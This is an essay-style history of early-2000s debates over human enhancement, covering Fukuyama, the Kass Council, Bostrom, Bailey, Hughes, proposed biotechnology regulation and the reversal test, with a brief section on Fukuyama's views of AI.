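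Fukuyama also expected rich parents to buy genetic enhancements first, so that over generations the elite might come to differ from other people genetically as well as socially. Thomas Jefferson had written that most of mankind was not born with saddles on their backs, for a favoured few to ride. Fukuyama asked what would happen to political rights if engineers could produce some people to serve and others to rule. He concluded that the state must ban reproductive cloning and have a regulator oversee most other techniques, favouring the treatment of illness over the enhancement of healthy people.

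This argument could mean that enhancement would remove the justification for equal rights, or that it would make people stop believing in them. The first claim is weak, partly because Fukuyama (2005) himself wrote in *Human biomedicine and the problem of governance* that human beings acquire full moral status gradually, before and after birth, and that this is why only adults have full political rights. When Walker asked whether Neanderthals would have had rights, Fukuyama said they posed "a real problem", and that there would be a very strong argument against giving full rights to a people who never developed past the age of seven.

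In each of these examples, someone lacks a capacity that a particular right requires. It does not follow that someone with more than the required capacity should have extra rights. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that everyone who has a minimum capacity for a sense of justice is owed equal justice, however much more of it others have. On that view, a posthuman genius and an ordinary voter are both above the minimum, so the existence of one does not reduce the justice owed to the other.

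The second claim, a prediction about politics, is harder to dismiss. Fukuyama pointed out to Walker that medieval aristocrats were taller than the poor because they ate better, and he thought this visible difference reinforced the belief that the classes should have different rights. Even a modern democracy can give some groups more rights than others, as Britain did by giving university graduates a second vote until 1948.

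### What "Beyond Therapy" objected to

Fukuyama's argument about division has little force against an enhancement that everyone could have. The Kass Council took up that harder case in *Beyond Therapy*, published in October 2003. The members discussed safety, fairness and social pressure, but they also tried to work out why a safe enhancement that everyone could choose freely might still be troubling.

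They organised the report around four things people want. The first was better children, which covered choosing embryos and giving stimulants to boisterous pupils, though the members doubted that parents would be able to design babies any time soon. The second was superior performance, especially in sport. The third was a body that does not age, and the fourth was happiness, through antidepressants or drugs that might dull painful memories. Many of these techniques already existed, so the report was less speculative than its subject suggests.

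Much of the report's concern was about the character of human activity. An athlete who trains gets stronger through something she does and understands. If she takes a drug instead, it works on her body whether or not she makes any effort, and she may have less reason to see the result as her own achievement.

Kass had tried out this argument on the other members in a paper they discussed on 16 January 2003. In the transcript (President's Council on Bioethics, *Beyond Therapy*, 2003), the theologian Gilbert Meilaender, who was broadly sympathetic, raised some awkward questions. He asked what was wrong with a drug that made someone happier, or more like her real self, and why choosing to take it was not itself an exercise of agency. He also asked how the argument could apply to germline changes, which are made before the child has any agency to lose.

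Kass did not object to a drug that stops a surgeon's hands from trembling or a pianist's from sweating, although neither use treats a disease. He said he would "have a hard time making the case against" correcting a fault in brain chemistry that made a person unhappy. But he insisted that feelings should bear some relation to events, and said there would be something grotesque about medicating a person to feel joy at the destruction of the World Trade Center. On germline changes, he admitted that everyone starts life with equipment they did not choose, and that it might make no difference to the child whether nature, God or an engineer supplied it. He also said that the longer he worked on the paper, the harder he found it to draw a clear line.

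These answers were honest, and they show that Kass was arguing against some bad uses of drugs rather than against enhancement in general. His argument is weakest against germline modification, the form of enhancement that legislators were most willing to ban, because a child with edited genes still has to practise to learn the piano.

Kass also admitted that he had "blundered" by considering mostly the choices of individuals, when the main worries might appear only in the aggregate, as Charles Krauthammer, Fukuyama and others had argued. One pupil who takes Ritalin to study harder may do no harm, but if half the class takes it, the others are under pressure to take it too, and teachers may begin to treat ordinary restlessness as a disorder. These effects on others give a government a better reason to intervene than Kass's worry about whether an achievement is really one's own.

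The Council proposed no laws in *Beyond Therapy*. A sympathetic reviewer for The New Atlantis thought this was the more ambitious choice, because citizens cannot leave questions about what makes a human life go well to experts. That is a reasonable view of the Council's job, but drafting a law would also have been difficult. A criminal law needs a fairly clear line, and the Council's chairman had just said how hard it was to find one. Fukuyama admired the report's subtlety, but he wanted an institution that could decide cases.

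### The world's most dangerous idea

In autumn 2004, the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals which idea would most threaten human welfare if people embraced it. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) nominated the movement to free humanity from its biological limits. He found it tempting to dismiss transhumanists as a cult, and mentioned their plans to freeze themselves and a press release headed "Cyborg Thinkers to Address Humanity's Future". He quoted no other transhumanist statement and did not name any transhumanists.

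Fukuyama thought "transhumanism of a sort" was implicit in much ordinary medical research, because the drugs and genetic tests that relieve illness can also enhance healthy people. He therefore did not need to show that the transhumanist movement was powerful. Transhumanists were useful to him because they openly stated an aim he thought others were pursuing without noticing.

Fukuyama thought transhumanism was dangerous partly because it looks reasonable in small increments. He expected people to "nibble at biotechnology's tempting offerings" without seeing the moral harm, rather than convert to transhumanism as a society. He thought equality might be the first thing lost. The equality that Jefferson proclaimed in 1776 excluded women and black people, and it took long political struggles to establish that being human is enough to have rights. If some people made themselves superior, he asked,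 what rights would they claim over those left behind, and could anyone else realistically choose not to follow them? He thought the threat was even greater for people in poor countries, who probably could not afford the technology.

His other argument was that we cannot foresee the results of altering human traits, because our good traits depend on our bad ones. He thought that people who were never aggressive could not defend themselves, for example, and that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. Altering one trait would therefore alter others. Fukuyama ended by asking people to be as humble about human nature as environmentalists had taught them to be about the rest of nature, but the essay does not propose a law.

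Competition plausibly explains why one small step would lead to another, since each family has a reason to follow the last. It is less clear why people would fail to notice the harm, given that parents and doctors were already arguing loudly about Ritalin. Fukuyama's prediction is most convincing where the harm builds up over decades and no single decision causes much of it, which is the situation Kass said he had neglected.

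### Two replies

The two best-known replies to Fukuyama's essay both borrowed its title. In *Transhumanism*, Bostrom (2004) identified three assumptions in Fukuyama's argument about equality: that there is a unique human essence, that only those who have it can have intrinsic value and deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would eliminate it.

Bostrom challenged the first assumption by pointing out that the human gene pool is always changing and that other primates closely resemble us. This does little to weaken the assumption, because a species can change slowly and closely resemble its relatives while still having typical traits, which is all Fukuyama's definition requires. Bostrom himself set the point aside.

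His objection to the second assumption is much better. If a visitor from space had consciousness and moral agency, we would surely not deny her moral status for lacking a human essence. Nor should people lose their rights for altering their own biology. Bostrom compared denying rights on such grounds to excluding people because of their sex or skin colour. Fukuyama has since moved some way towards this view. He told Walker that dogs have some of the traits that make up Factor X, and that this is why people are reluctant to treat them as mere tools.

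As for the third assumption, Bostrom said a person with a longer healthy life, a better memory and more control over her emotions would still be a moral agent, and perhaps a better one. He is right about the enhancements transhumanists recommend. But Fukuyama also feared how others might use the same techniques, including governments that want obedient citizens, and transhumanists' good intentions do not protect against that.

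Bostrom thus refutes the claim that enhancement would destroy the justification for equal rights. He does not show that people would keep respecting those rights, and he agrees that discrimination for or against enhanced people is a real concern. His remedy is to make enhancements as cheap and widely available as possible. That would reduce the division between rich and poor, but it would not relieve the pressure on people who would rather not be enhanced, and might increase it. Fukuyama also joked that transhumanists were the last group he would like to see live forever, and Bostrom, less fairly, took this as a wish for their deaths.

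Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, replied in its article *Transhumanism* that people have been freeing themselves from biological constraints since someone first sharpened a stick. He listed fire, farming, vaccines and contraception among the later steps. He anticipated that Fukuyama might answer that these inventions left our innate capacities alone, and he conceded that this was a fair point.

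He then tested the idea that a human being must have the full range of human emotions by imagining that engineers found a gene for suicidal depression and learned to suppress it. Most people never suffer from suicidal depression, and they are no less human than people who do, such as Sylvia Plath. This refutes the claim that every emotion is essential to being human, but it does not answer Fukuyama's warning about unforeseen results, because the same gene might have another important function. For example, He Jiankui tried to disable a gene in his patients' embryos. People who lack a working copy of that gene resist the most common forms of HIV, but they seem more likely to become seriously ill from West Nile virus.

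Bailey expected enhancement to reduce inequality. He thought the first enhancements would be pills that nearly everyone could buy, and that parents would later give their children beneficial genes that other children already had by luck. His argument is plausible for cheap changes within the normal human range, but it does not address changes that would take a child well beyond that range, which were the ones that worried Fukuyama.

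Bailey's best argument is that tyranny and slavery were common when everybody was unenhanced, so political equality cannot have come from biology. Liberal societies apply the same law to the brilliant and the stupid, and he saw no reason why they could not extend it to posthumans. He is right that a shared biology does not guarantee equality. But slaveholders worked hard to persuade themselves that the people they owned were naturally inferior, and a real difference in ability would have made that easier. Bailey suspected that liberal institutions would go on restraining the strong, as they had increasingly done. Both he and Fukuyama were making political predictions, with little evidence about how people would treat a group with superior inborn abilities.

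Fukuyama told Walker that unanticipated consequences were probably among the most powerful dangers. Neither reply addressed them properly. The risk of such consequences justifies more caution about a heritable change, which reaches every descendant, than about a pill that a patient can stop taking. But this is a safety concern, and a person can take it seriously without believing in Factor X.

### A regulator on the British model

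Fukuyama worked for several years on how regulation could work in practice. In December 2004 the President's Council on Bioethics held a session on regulation under his name, *Biotechnology and Public Policy* (2004). In his 2005 article he described American oversight as a patchwork. The FDA regulates drugs thoroughly, but only for safety and effectiveness, and it does not regulate the practice of medicine, so fertility clinics largely escape its oversight. NIH can impose ethical conditions, but only on federally funded research. He did not think Congress had the time or expertise to debate each new technique.

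Fukuyama's model was Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which Parliament created in 1990, six years after a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a regulator. Parliament decides the main moral questions, such as whether to allow research on embryos, and the authority licenses and inspects clinics and laboratories. Fukuyama wanted the same division of labour. He noted that a regulator can serve a permissive or a restrictive policy, since Britain's permitted research cloning and Canada's prohibited it.

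Kass argued that a ban on cloned babies is unenforceable unless it covers cloned embryos. Fukuyama said that this problem had been one of his own reasons for supporting a broad cloning ban, but that an agency that kept track of every embryo would solve it. He voted for the Council's four-year moratorium on research cloning partly because he thought it would take at least that long to set up such a system.

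Fukuyama and Franco Furger, a Swiss technology consultant, published the full proposal in 2006 as *Beyond Bioethics*, a book of about 400 pages. In an announcement of the same title in *The American Interest* (2006), Fukuyama said they both supported embryonic stem cell research and found Bush's policy too restrictive, but wanted much stronger regulation of it. He blamed the deadlock on well-organised groups at either extreme, and said polls showed that most Americans were in between.

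Bailey attended the launch on Capitol Hill, and his account in Reason, *Medievalizing Biotech Regulation*, is hostile but detailed. The president would appoint the agency's commissioners, and a board of patients, doctors, scientists and companies would advise them. Randomly chosen members of the public would discuss the issues online. The commissioners would follow a ranked list of principles, of which the first was the health of children and the fourth was to put treatment ahead of enhancement.

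| Prohibited | Allowed under regulation |
|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | Research cloning |
| Germline modification | Genetic testing of IVF embryos |
| Creating human–animal chimeras for reproduction | Choosing an embryo's sex |
| Procedures that alter the genetic relationship of parents to children | Selling eggs, sperm and embryos (certain aspects) |
| Patents on human embryos | |

The agency would therefore have covered only part of what worried Fukuyama. It would not have regulated Prozac, Ritalin, steroids or drugs to slow ageing. The ban on germline modification directly addressed his fear of a divided species, but most of the agency's daily work would have been supervising fertility clinics.

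Bailey objected that government had a terrible record of regulating reproduction. The Comstock Laws of 1873 had banned information about contraception, and by the 1960s American states had forcibly sterilised some 66,000 people. He thought Fukuyama's agency would likewise let strangers vote on what kind of children other people could have. The comparison with sterilisation is unfair, because refusing a couple a procedure is much less serious than operating on them against their will. But it is reasonable to worry about giving appointed officials a general power over reproductive ethics, especially when one president could appoint most of them. Bailey himself would have banned some things on moral grounds, such as an attempt to create a half-human, half-chimpanzee baby, so he disagreed with Fukuyama mainly about how much to ban and who should decide.

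The two men also disagreed about whether regulation would help scientists. Fukuyama credited the British authority with putting Britain ahead in stem cell research. Bailey cited a *Guardian* report in which Alison Murdoch, a stem cell researcher who directed a fertility clinic in Newcastle, complained that the government had wrapped barbed wire around the work. They may both have been right, since British scientists had a clear legal right to do research that the American government would not fund, but also had to complete a lot of paperwork.

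Bioethicists took the proposal seriously. The Hastings Center's *Regulating Reprogenetics* presented a version of it with four essays offering contrasting views. Susannah Baruch of the Genetics and Public Policy Center wrote in a letter about the plan that, according to her center's research, people did not want the government to regulate these matters. This is compatible with Fukuyama's polls, because a voter can hold a moderate opinion about embryo research and still not want a new agency. Some of the plan's more sympathetic readers were on the left. Richard Hayes, the director of the Center for Genetics and Society, was among the commentators at a public presentation, according to his center's *Beyond Bioethics*. In a review quoted in *CGS's Hayes on Fukuyama and Furger* (Reynolds, 2007), Hayes returned to his center's fear of genetic inequality.

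### Why Congress did not create it

Congress never set up the agency. Fukuyama had explained most of the reasons in 2005, before he published the plan. He argued that abortion was far more divisive in the United States than in Britain, and that any proposal involving embryos got caught up in that dispute. He blamed both sides, since he thought supporters of abortion rights would be just as suspicious of a government body that monitored reproduction.

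Fukuyama's own conditions made the problem worse. He thought Congress could delegate decisions only after it had agreed on the regulation's purpose, and that Congress and the courts, not the agency, had to settle the status of embryos. But Congress had been deadlocked over embryos since 1998. The agency was meant to get around that deadlock, yet it could not begin most of its work until the deadlock ended.

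Fukuyama expected that Congress might act only after a scandal on the scale of thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies and led Congress to strengthen the FDA's powers in 1962. According to Bailey, he wanted the proposal ready for that moment. The closest event to such a scandal was He Jiankui's 2018 announcement of gene-edited babies. China imprisoned He and later made it a specific crime to implant a gene-edited embryo. In the United States, the rider on the FDA's budget already blocked such trials, so Congress could respond by renewing it.

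The rider is much cruder than a regulator. Britain's authority decides patient by patient whether to allow the replacement of a mother's faulty mitochondria, while the American rule blocks every case. Fukuyama and Furger's proposal might not have allowed the technique either, since their list of prohibitions could easily have covered one that gives a child DNA from a third person.

### Enhancement since 2006

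Walker counted three children born from edited embryos, all in China. Fukuyama told him he had not necessarily expected more by then, but still thought it would happen because it was "such an obvious path for somebody with a lot of money and ambition". In the 1990s, Fukuyama had expected biotechnology to be more consequential than the internet, but he admitted that the internet had disrupted society far more than he had imagined.

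Selection has spread much more widely than editing. Many American fertility clinics let parents choose a child's sex without a medical reason, which British law forbids. At least two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, have begun offering to rank IVF embryos by predicted intelligence, but British clinics may not use such rankings to choose embryos. The gains are probably small. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that parents who picked the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about two and a half IQ points on average, though better predictions could raise that figure.

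These are the small, reasonable-looking steps that Fukuyama described, and American parents can take them largely because no agency has the power to object on ethical grounds. They have not produced anything like a separate class of people. A difference of two or three points is far smaller than the differences between siblings, so it is too early to say whether his warning about division was right.

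### Fukuyama and Kass on artificial intelligence

Walker asked Fukuyama whether AI or biotechnology was more likely to bring about a posthuman future. Fukuyama said it was hard to know, and that it might be a combination, as computers and brains gradually merged. He thought general-purpose AI was "really, really big" but did not want to predict where it would lead. He expected it to develop quickly, which worried him because institutions always take time to adapt to new technology.

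Fukuyama was reluctant to grant Factor X to a machine. A chatbot can already pass for a person in conversation, but he thought the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its behaviour is indistinguishable from a human's, was ridiculous. He said most people would find consciousness and emotion missing, and he had no idea how anyone could find out whether a machine had them. His argument about equality therefore carries over to AI only in part. If people came to believe that some machines were conscious, they would have to argue about who counts as an equal, but that question doesn't arise for a machine that feels nothing, however powerful it is.

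Fukuyama considered power the most important issue. In *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, a podcast episode on AI's existential threat to humanity, he predicted that people would delegate too much authority to machines. People already let computers process information for them, and he suspected that they would eventually let machines make life-and-death decisions too.

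Fukuyama sounded much less alarmed in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, published in October 2025. He said he was in no position to judge whether superintelligence was possible, but doubted that it would make economies grow by 10 or 20 per cent a year, because a shortage of intelligence does not hold growth back. Engineers already know how to build a good municipal water system, but poor cities lack one because residents do not want to pay more, workers fear for their jobs, and armed gangs profit from reselling water. He wrote that a machine could understand these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them.

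That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of explosive growth, but it is little reassurance about safety, since a system could do great harm without making anyone richer. It is also compatible with his worry about delegation. The machine in his example can't fix the water supply because nobody has put it in charge, and he expects people to put machines in charge of more and more. In the column, he does not call for any limit on AI research.

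Kass does not seem to have published a statement of his own about AI. However, according to The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, the American Enterprise Institute, where he is a senior fellow emeritus, recently set up an AI ethics council modelled on the bioethics council he chaired.

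## How transhumanists responded

Four months after the Kass Council published *Beyond Therapy*, the Extropy Institute responded with the Vital Progress Summit, an online debate about the report that ran from 15 to 29 February 2004. Natasha Vita-More, the institute's president, chaired it. In *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), the institute called the Council's report ultraconservative and promised a "ProActionary Statement" against both the report and the precautionary principle. Over the next few years, other transhumanists answered with philosophical articles, a political programme and new organisations.

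### The summit and the proactionary principle

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that when an activity threatens serious harm, governments may restrict it before scientists have proved that the harm will follow. It was an odd target for a reply to a report that had proposed no laws, but it was more relevant to the campaigns against germline modification, where opponents stressed unknown risks to later generations.

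The summit's publicity focused on health. In a release by the Extropy Institute (2004), Vita-More said that nobody had the right to make people enter old age "crippled or feeble", and the institute promised to answer "anti-biotech activists and Luddites". Kurzweil (2004) was more conciliatory in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, which he began by calling technology a double-edged sword that had brought longer lives along with new dangers.

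Max More then turned the discussions into a principle. In *The Proactionary Principle*, he named ten keynote participants, including Kurzweil, Gregory Stock and Ronald Bailey of Reason, and thanked Lee Silver for his support. Two years earlier, the Center for Genetics and Society had quoted Stock and Silver as advocates of a new eugenics. The label was hostile, but the Center had some reason to associate the two men with transhumanists.

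More's principle starts from the claim that the freedom to innovate is very valuable to humanity, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology. An early wording, which Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) reproduced in May, required people considering a restriction to judge risks by the available science rather than popular perception, count the benefits that the restriction would forgo, and keep any measure in proportion to the danger. By July 2005 *The Proactionary Principle* had become more even-handed. Version 1.2 gave responsibilities to people who develop and deploy technologies as well as to those who would restrict them. It also called for regulators to set a point for reconsidering each restriction.

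Counting forgone benefits is sensible. Bush's funding rule probably delayed American stem cell research by a few years, and a patient could lose a great deal in that time. More's principle would also have allowed some bans. Animal experiments had shown that cloning a child would be very dangerous, so a legislator in 2004 could have met the principle's burden of proof without mentioning repugnance or posthumans.

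The principle is much less helpful about unlikely catastrophes. One of its rules, which a blogger at Econlib (2007) praised, is to deal with "known and proven threats" before hypothetical ones. But the self-copying machines that Joy feared would be hypothetical until someone built one, and by then a restriction might be useless. Version 1.2 also gave priority to irreversible effects. Human extinction would be irreversible, but a small chance of it is very uncertain, so the two rules conflict.

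Max More kept revising his Proactionary Principle. *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* criticized the precautionary principle for a strong bias towards the status quo, even though feeding billions more people would require new technologies. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, took up the idea on his site The Technium, arguing that inaction also has downsides and unintended effects. No legislature seems to have adopted the Proactionary Principle.

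### Hughes's democratic transhumanism

James Hughes thought defending the freedom to innovate would not win enough support. In a 2002 strategy paper, which Gleiberman (2023) calls important in *Effective Altruism*, he urged transhumanists to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments had to make the new technologies safe and distribute them fairly. He expected this to help them gain credibility and answer their critics, whom he called "bio-luddites".

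Hughes developed the programme, which he called democratic transhumanism, in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (November 2004). He wanted regulators to test enhancements for safety and effectiveness, as they test other medical products, and public health systems to provide them to everyone. Adults would have a right to control their own bodies. He also argued that citizenship should depend on being a person, meaning a self-aware being with desires and plans, rather than on belonging to the human species. A posthuman could therefore be a citizen, and great apes would have a claim to some rights.

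Hughes answered the left-wing critics better than More did, because he proposed to give poor parents whatever advantages rich parents could buy for their children. He also agreed with Fukuyama that biotechnology needed stronger public oversight, though he would not have told a regulator to favour treatment over enhancement. The weakness of his programme is that it depends on governments providing public access to enhancements before they allow them to be sold. The United States did not guarantee its citizens ordinary medical care in 2004, so the rich would probably have had enhancements long before a public programme offered them to anyone else. Hughes could argue that this was a reason to reform health care, but the Center for Genetics and Society could respond that germline modification should be banned until that reform had happened.

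In 2004 Hughes and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a small think tank, and Hughes became executive director of the World Transhumanist Association. The journalist William Saletan later reported that libertarians and the liberal left began fighting within the Association that year, and that it ended up leaning centre-left. The Extropy Institute had announced a second summit for the winter of 2005 but closed in 2006, saying its mission was essentially complete. In 2008 the World Transhumanist Association began calling itself Humanity+, a name that makes the movement sound like an addition to humanity rather than a replacement for it.

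### Posthuman dignity

The Kass Council often appealed to human dignity. Ruth Macklin, a bioethicist who was not a transhumanist, attacked the idea in a December 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial, "Dignity is a useless concept". She argued that appeals to dignity either restate clearer principles, mainly respect for persons and their choices, or are slogans that add nothing. She complained that the Council's cloning report relied on the word without explaining how to tell when something violates dignity.

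In his 2005 article "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity", Bostrom agreed that people sometimes use dignity as a substitute for clear ideas, but he wanted to keep the word and extend it to posthumans. He distinguished dignity as moral status, the right of every person to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have in very different degrees, and argued that a posthuman could have both.

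Bostrom accused Fukuyama of assuming that there is a fixed amount of moral status, so that granting it to posthumans would take some away from infants or disabled people. When Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who were not white, the people who already had it did not lose it. This is good evidence that the amount is not fixed, but in all these cases the newcomers had roughly the same abilities as the people who admitted them, whereas posthumans might one day be the ones deciding how to treat us.

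Bostrom addressed that fear in his reply to George Annas and his co-authors, who had predicted slavery or slaughter. He doubted that people would divide into two species, and expected a continuous range of modified and unmodified people with overlapping abilities. He added that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already gang up on the shortest 10 per cent, and that laws and institutions help to prevent this. The comparison works for moderate enhancements but is weaker for extreme ones, because the police, who can restrain tall people, might not be able to restrain someone far more capable than the whole force.

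Bostrom recognised this problem and treated it separately. He wrote that anyone planning to create a being powerful enough to take over the planet would have a duty to make sure it had humane inclinations. He thought superintelligent machines might raise the issue in a few decades, and that a programmer "should be required to make a strong case" that launching one would be safer than the alternative. This requirement reverses More's burden of proof for superintelligent machines.

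Bostrom answered Kass's warnings about *Brave New World* by pointing out that Huxley's characters are not posthumans. Their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them, and their abilities are in many ways below ours. He thought the best protection against such a society was to defend people's freedom to make their own choices about their bodies and their children. That answers the fear that a dictator would breed obedient subjects, but not Kass's worry that people would end up in the same condition through their own free choices.

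Bostrom also accused bioconservatives of a double standard. Critics in the 1970s had predicted that children conceived by IVF would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned about their origins, and they were wrong. He asked readers to imagine that playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical. Nobody would call for a ban, he argued, on the grounds that a violinist might one day feel that her parents had programmed her, yet critics of genetic enhancement make a similar argument. Habermas could reply that a child can reject her parents' musical ambitions but cannot reject her genes. Still, Bostrom was right that campaigners had often treated guesses about psychology as strong evidence.

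#### The Council's volume on dignity

The President's Council on Bioethics answered its critics with a book of essays, *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008). By then Kass had left and the physician Edmund Pellegrino was chairman. The contributors included Kass and Robert George, but also several people who disagreed with them, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Patricia Churchland and Martha Nussbaum. Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, also wrote a chapter, four years after transhumanists had organised a summit against the Council.

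Bostrom focused on dignity as a quality, drawing on an essay by the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associated it with traits such as composure and self-possession. Bostrom argued that some enhancements could increase a person's dignity, for example by strengthening self-control, while others could reduce it. Charles Rubin, who had called Moravec and Kurzweil extinctionists in 2003, replied in *Commentary on Bostrom*, which The New Atlantis hosts. He thought this point about enhancements was obvious and objected more to the chapter's ending, an imaginary visit to a posthuman world. Rubin argued that many passages in Kolnai warn against such a world and that Bostrom had not dealt with them. If so, Bostrom used Kolnai's list of dignified traits without addressing his doubts about people who try to remake everything to suit themselves.

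The psychologist Steven Pinker, another critic from outside the movement, reviewed the book in *The New Republic* in May 2008 under the title "The Stupidity of Dignity". He agreed with Macklin that respect for autonomy could mostly replace dignity as a principle. He added that ideas of dignity vary between times and places, and that people readily give up dignity for something they value more, as when they agree to a colonoscopy. He also noted that dictators insist on their dignity and punish people who mock them. But he conceded that people are more likely to treat someone well if they see her as dignified, which is some reason not to strip people of dignity.

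Macklin and Pinker showed that calling something a violation of human dignity is not enough to justify a criminal law, though they did not show that such objections are baseless. Legislators who can identify the harm do not need to appeal to dignity, and the limits on embryo research that won the widest support mostly prohibited a specific act, such as starting a pregnancy to harvest tissue.

### The reversal test

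Bostrom and Toby Ord, a fellow philosopher at Oxford, suspected that much of the opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of Californian electricity customers as one piece of evidence that the bias is common. Researchers offered the same six combinations of price and reliability to two groups, one of which had a much more reliable supply than the other. About 60 per cent of the group with the more reliable supply and about 58 per cent of the other group chose to keep what they had. Fewer than 6 per cent in either group chose what the other group had.

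The test applies when someone believes that increasing some quantity, such as intelligence or length of healthy life, would make the world worse. She must then say whether decreasing it would make the world better. If she says no, she is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, which means that a small change in either direction would do harm. A quantity that can take many values has very few such points, so the present level is unlikely to be one of them by chance. She therefore has to explain why it is. If she can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

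Bostrom and Ord applied the test to what *Beyond Therapy* had said about ageing. The Council worried that a life with no end in sight might lose some of its worth, and wondered whether people had "already gone too far in increasing longevity". It then said it would not favour shortening the average lifespan, and that the present one was not necessarily ideal. American life expectancy had risen by about thirty years over the previous century. The Council apparently welcomed those years but had doubts about the next thirty, and Bostrom and Ord reasonably asked it to explain the difference.

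They described several ways to pass the test:

- Evolution may have set the quantity at the best level. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, but less so for intelligence, because modern life makes demands that life on the savanna did not.
- The cost of changing may exceed the benefit. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious gain.
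- The change may carry a risk of large losses and little prospect of gain.
- People may have duties to those who exist now, or who will exist anyway, but no duty to create better-off people in their place.

The Council could have tried the second or third of these. Much longer lives might strain pensions, for example, or keep the same people in powerful jobs for a century. The argument would then have been about how large these harms were, which is easier to investigate than whether a long life loses its meaning.

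Bostrom and Ord added a second test to deal with such replies. In it, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a safe gene therapy will permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. People should surely take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, everyone will become cleverer than people are today. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the result is good in that case, it would also be good to reach it without any poisoning.

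The main objection to Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is that a preference for what already exists can be rational. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, considers the view that existing things of value deserve some loyalty because they exist. A museum would not burn a good painting to make room for a slightly better one, and its curators need not think the painting is the best possible. Similarly, someone could oppose changing human beings in either direction because she values those who already exist. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, also argues that Bostrom and Ord missed a way to meet the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.

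Nebel's objection is much stronger against replacing people than against improving their lives. A woman who lives thirty healthy years longer still exists, with everything that was valuable about her, so loyalty to existing things gives little reason to deny her the extra years. But if humanity were replaced by a different kind of being, what existed before would be gone, however good the new beings' lives were.

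The test is also least informative about the changes bioconservatives feared most. Bostrom and Ord admitted that it gives a less definite answer for a very large change, which could overshoot the best level even if a small step in the same direction would help. It assumes the technology is medically safe, and it considers only consequences, whereas some of Kass's objections were to the attempt to control human nature. Michael Sandel, who sat on the Council, may pass the test easily, because he seemed to think parents already had too much control over their children. The test is useful against someone who says that a few more IQ points or years of life would do no good, but not for deciding whether to become posthuman.

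### Whether the criticism changed the movement

Transhumanists' public statements became more moderate in some ways, but this began before Kass and Fukuyama attacked them. The early Extropians' libertarian tone was already a liability by the late 1990s, according to Gleiberman, and the World Transhumanist Association was partly a response to it. The Extropians were changing too. The 1998 version of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), subtitled "A Transhumanist Declaration", already compared transhumanists to humanists and said that they favoured reason and progress. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) offered a framework for "continuously improving the human condition", a phrase unlikely to alarm many readers.

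The criticism probably reinforced this change, since Hughes cited the need to answer opponents as a reason for his strategy in 2002. Slides from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (2005) presented transhumanism as a continuation of humanism, rooted in eighteenth-century rationalism. The movement's hopes changed much less than its politics. The same slides expressed the hope that people would move "beyond what most would describe as human", and Bostrom openly defended the posthuman in a 2005 article. A critic who quoted either source in 2005 would have been quoting views the movement had not disowned.

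The attack also seems to have raised the movement's profile, at least among academics and commentators. Reason's *Live from Extro-5* (2001) had already covered an Extropian conference in San Jose five months before Bush created the Council, but Fukuyama's essay brought transhumanism to the readers of *Foreign Policy*, and Bostrom answered it directly. His dignity article drew a response from religious conservatives in First Things' *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”*, and Bostrom reported that an anthology of the best papers in the journal *Bioethics* had included it. The invitation to write for the Council's own volume came soon after.

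Criticism was only one reason for this success. In 2005 Bostrom became director of Oxford's new Future of Humanity Institute, which a gift from the technology writer and entrepreneur James Martin had made possible. The attention did not produce a mass movement, but it is hard to find a case where transhumanists lost anything they already had because they were called dangerous.

### Who did the lobbying

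Transhumanists opposed the cloning and stem cell restrictions, but other people did most of the effective lobbying against them. Christopher Reeve testified to a Senate committee in favour of research cloning in March 2002. The next month forty Nobel laureates signed a statement against a ban on it. The Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research brought together patients' groups, universities and scientific societies to press Congress. Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, publicly supported embryonic stem cell research in 2004. Patients' families were also prominent in the campaign for Proposition 71.

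Unlike transhumanists, these campaigners had money, local members in every state and a cause that a Republican senator could support without defending immortality. They also wanted much less than transhumanists did. Patients hoping for a treatment had good reason to avoid people who talked about uploading their minds, since opponents would have used the connection against them.

The groups overlapped somewhat. Michael West, who supported the Vital Progress Summit, ran Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company trying to clone human embryos for their stem cells. He had testified to Congress about the research, but he mattered to legislators as a scientist and an executive. Even without the transhumanist movement, the Senate would very probably have failed to pass Brownback's bill.

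### Admitting the risks

Transhumanists may have influenced research about future technologies more than legislation. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, gives a hostile explanation of how they gained this influence. She borrows the term "inoculation" for admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack. In her account, transhumanists learned to talk about the dangers of AI and biotechnology while still promoting both. This made them sound responsible and let them present the technologies as inevitable, so that policymakers would ask how to build them safely, not whether to build them.

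Gleiberman also calls effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Many effective altruists came to believe that protecting the far future should be a leading moral priority, an idea she traces to Bostrom and other transhumanists.

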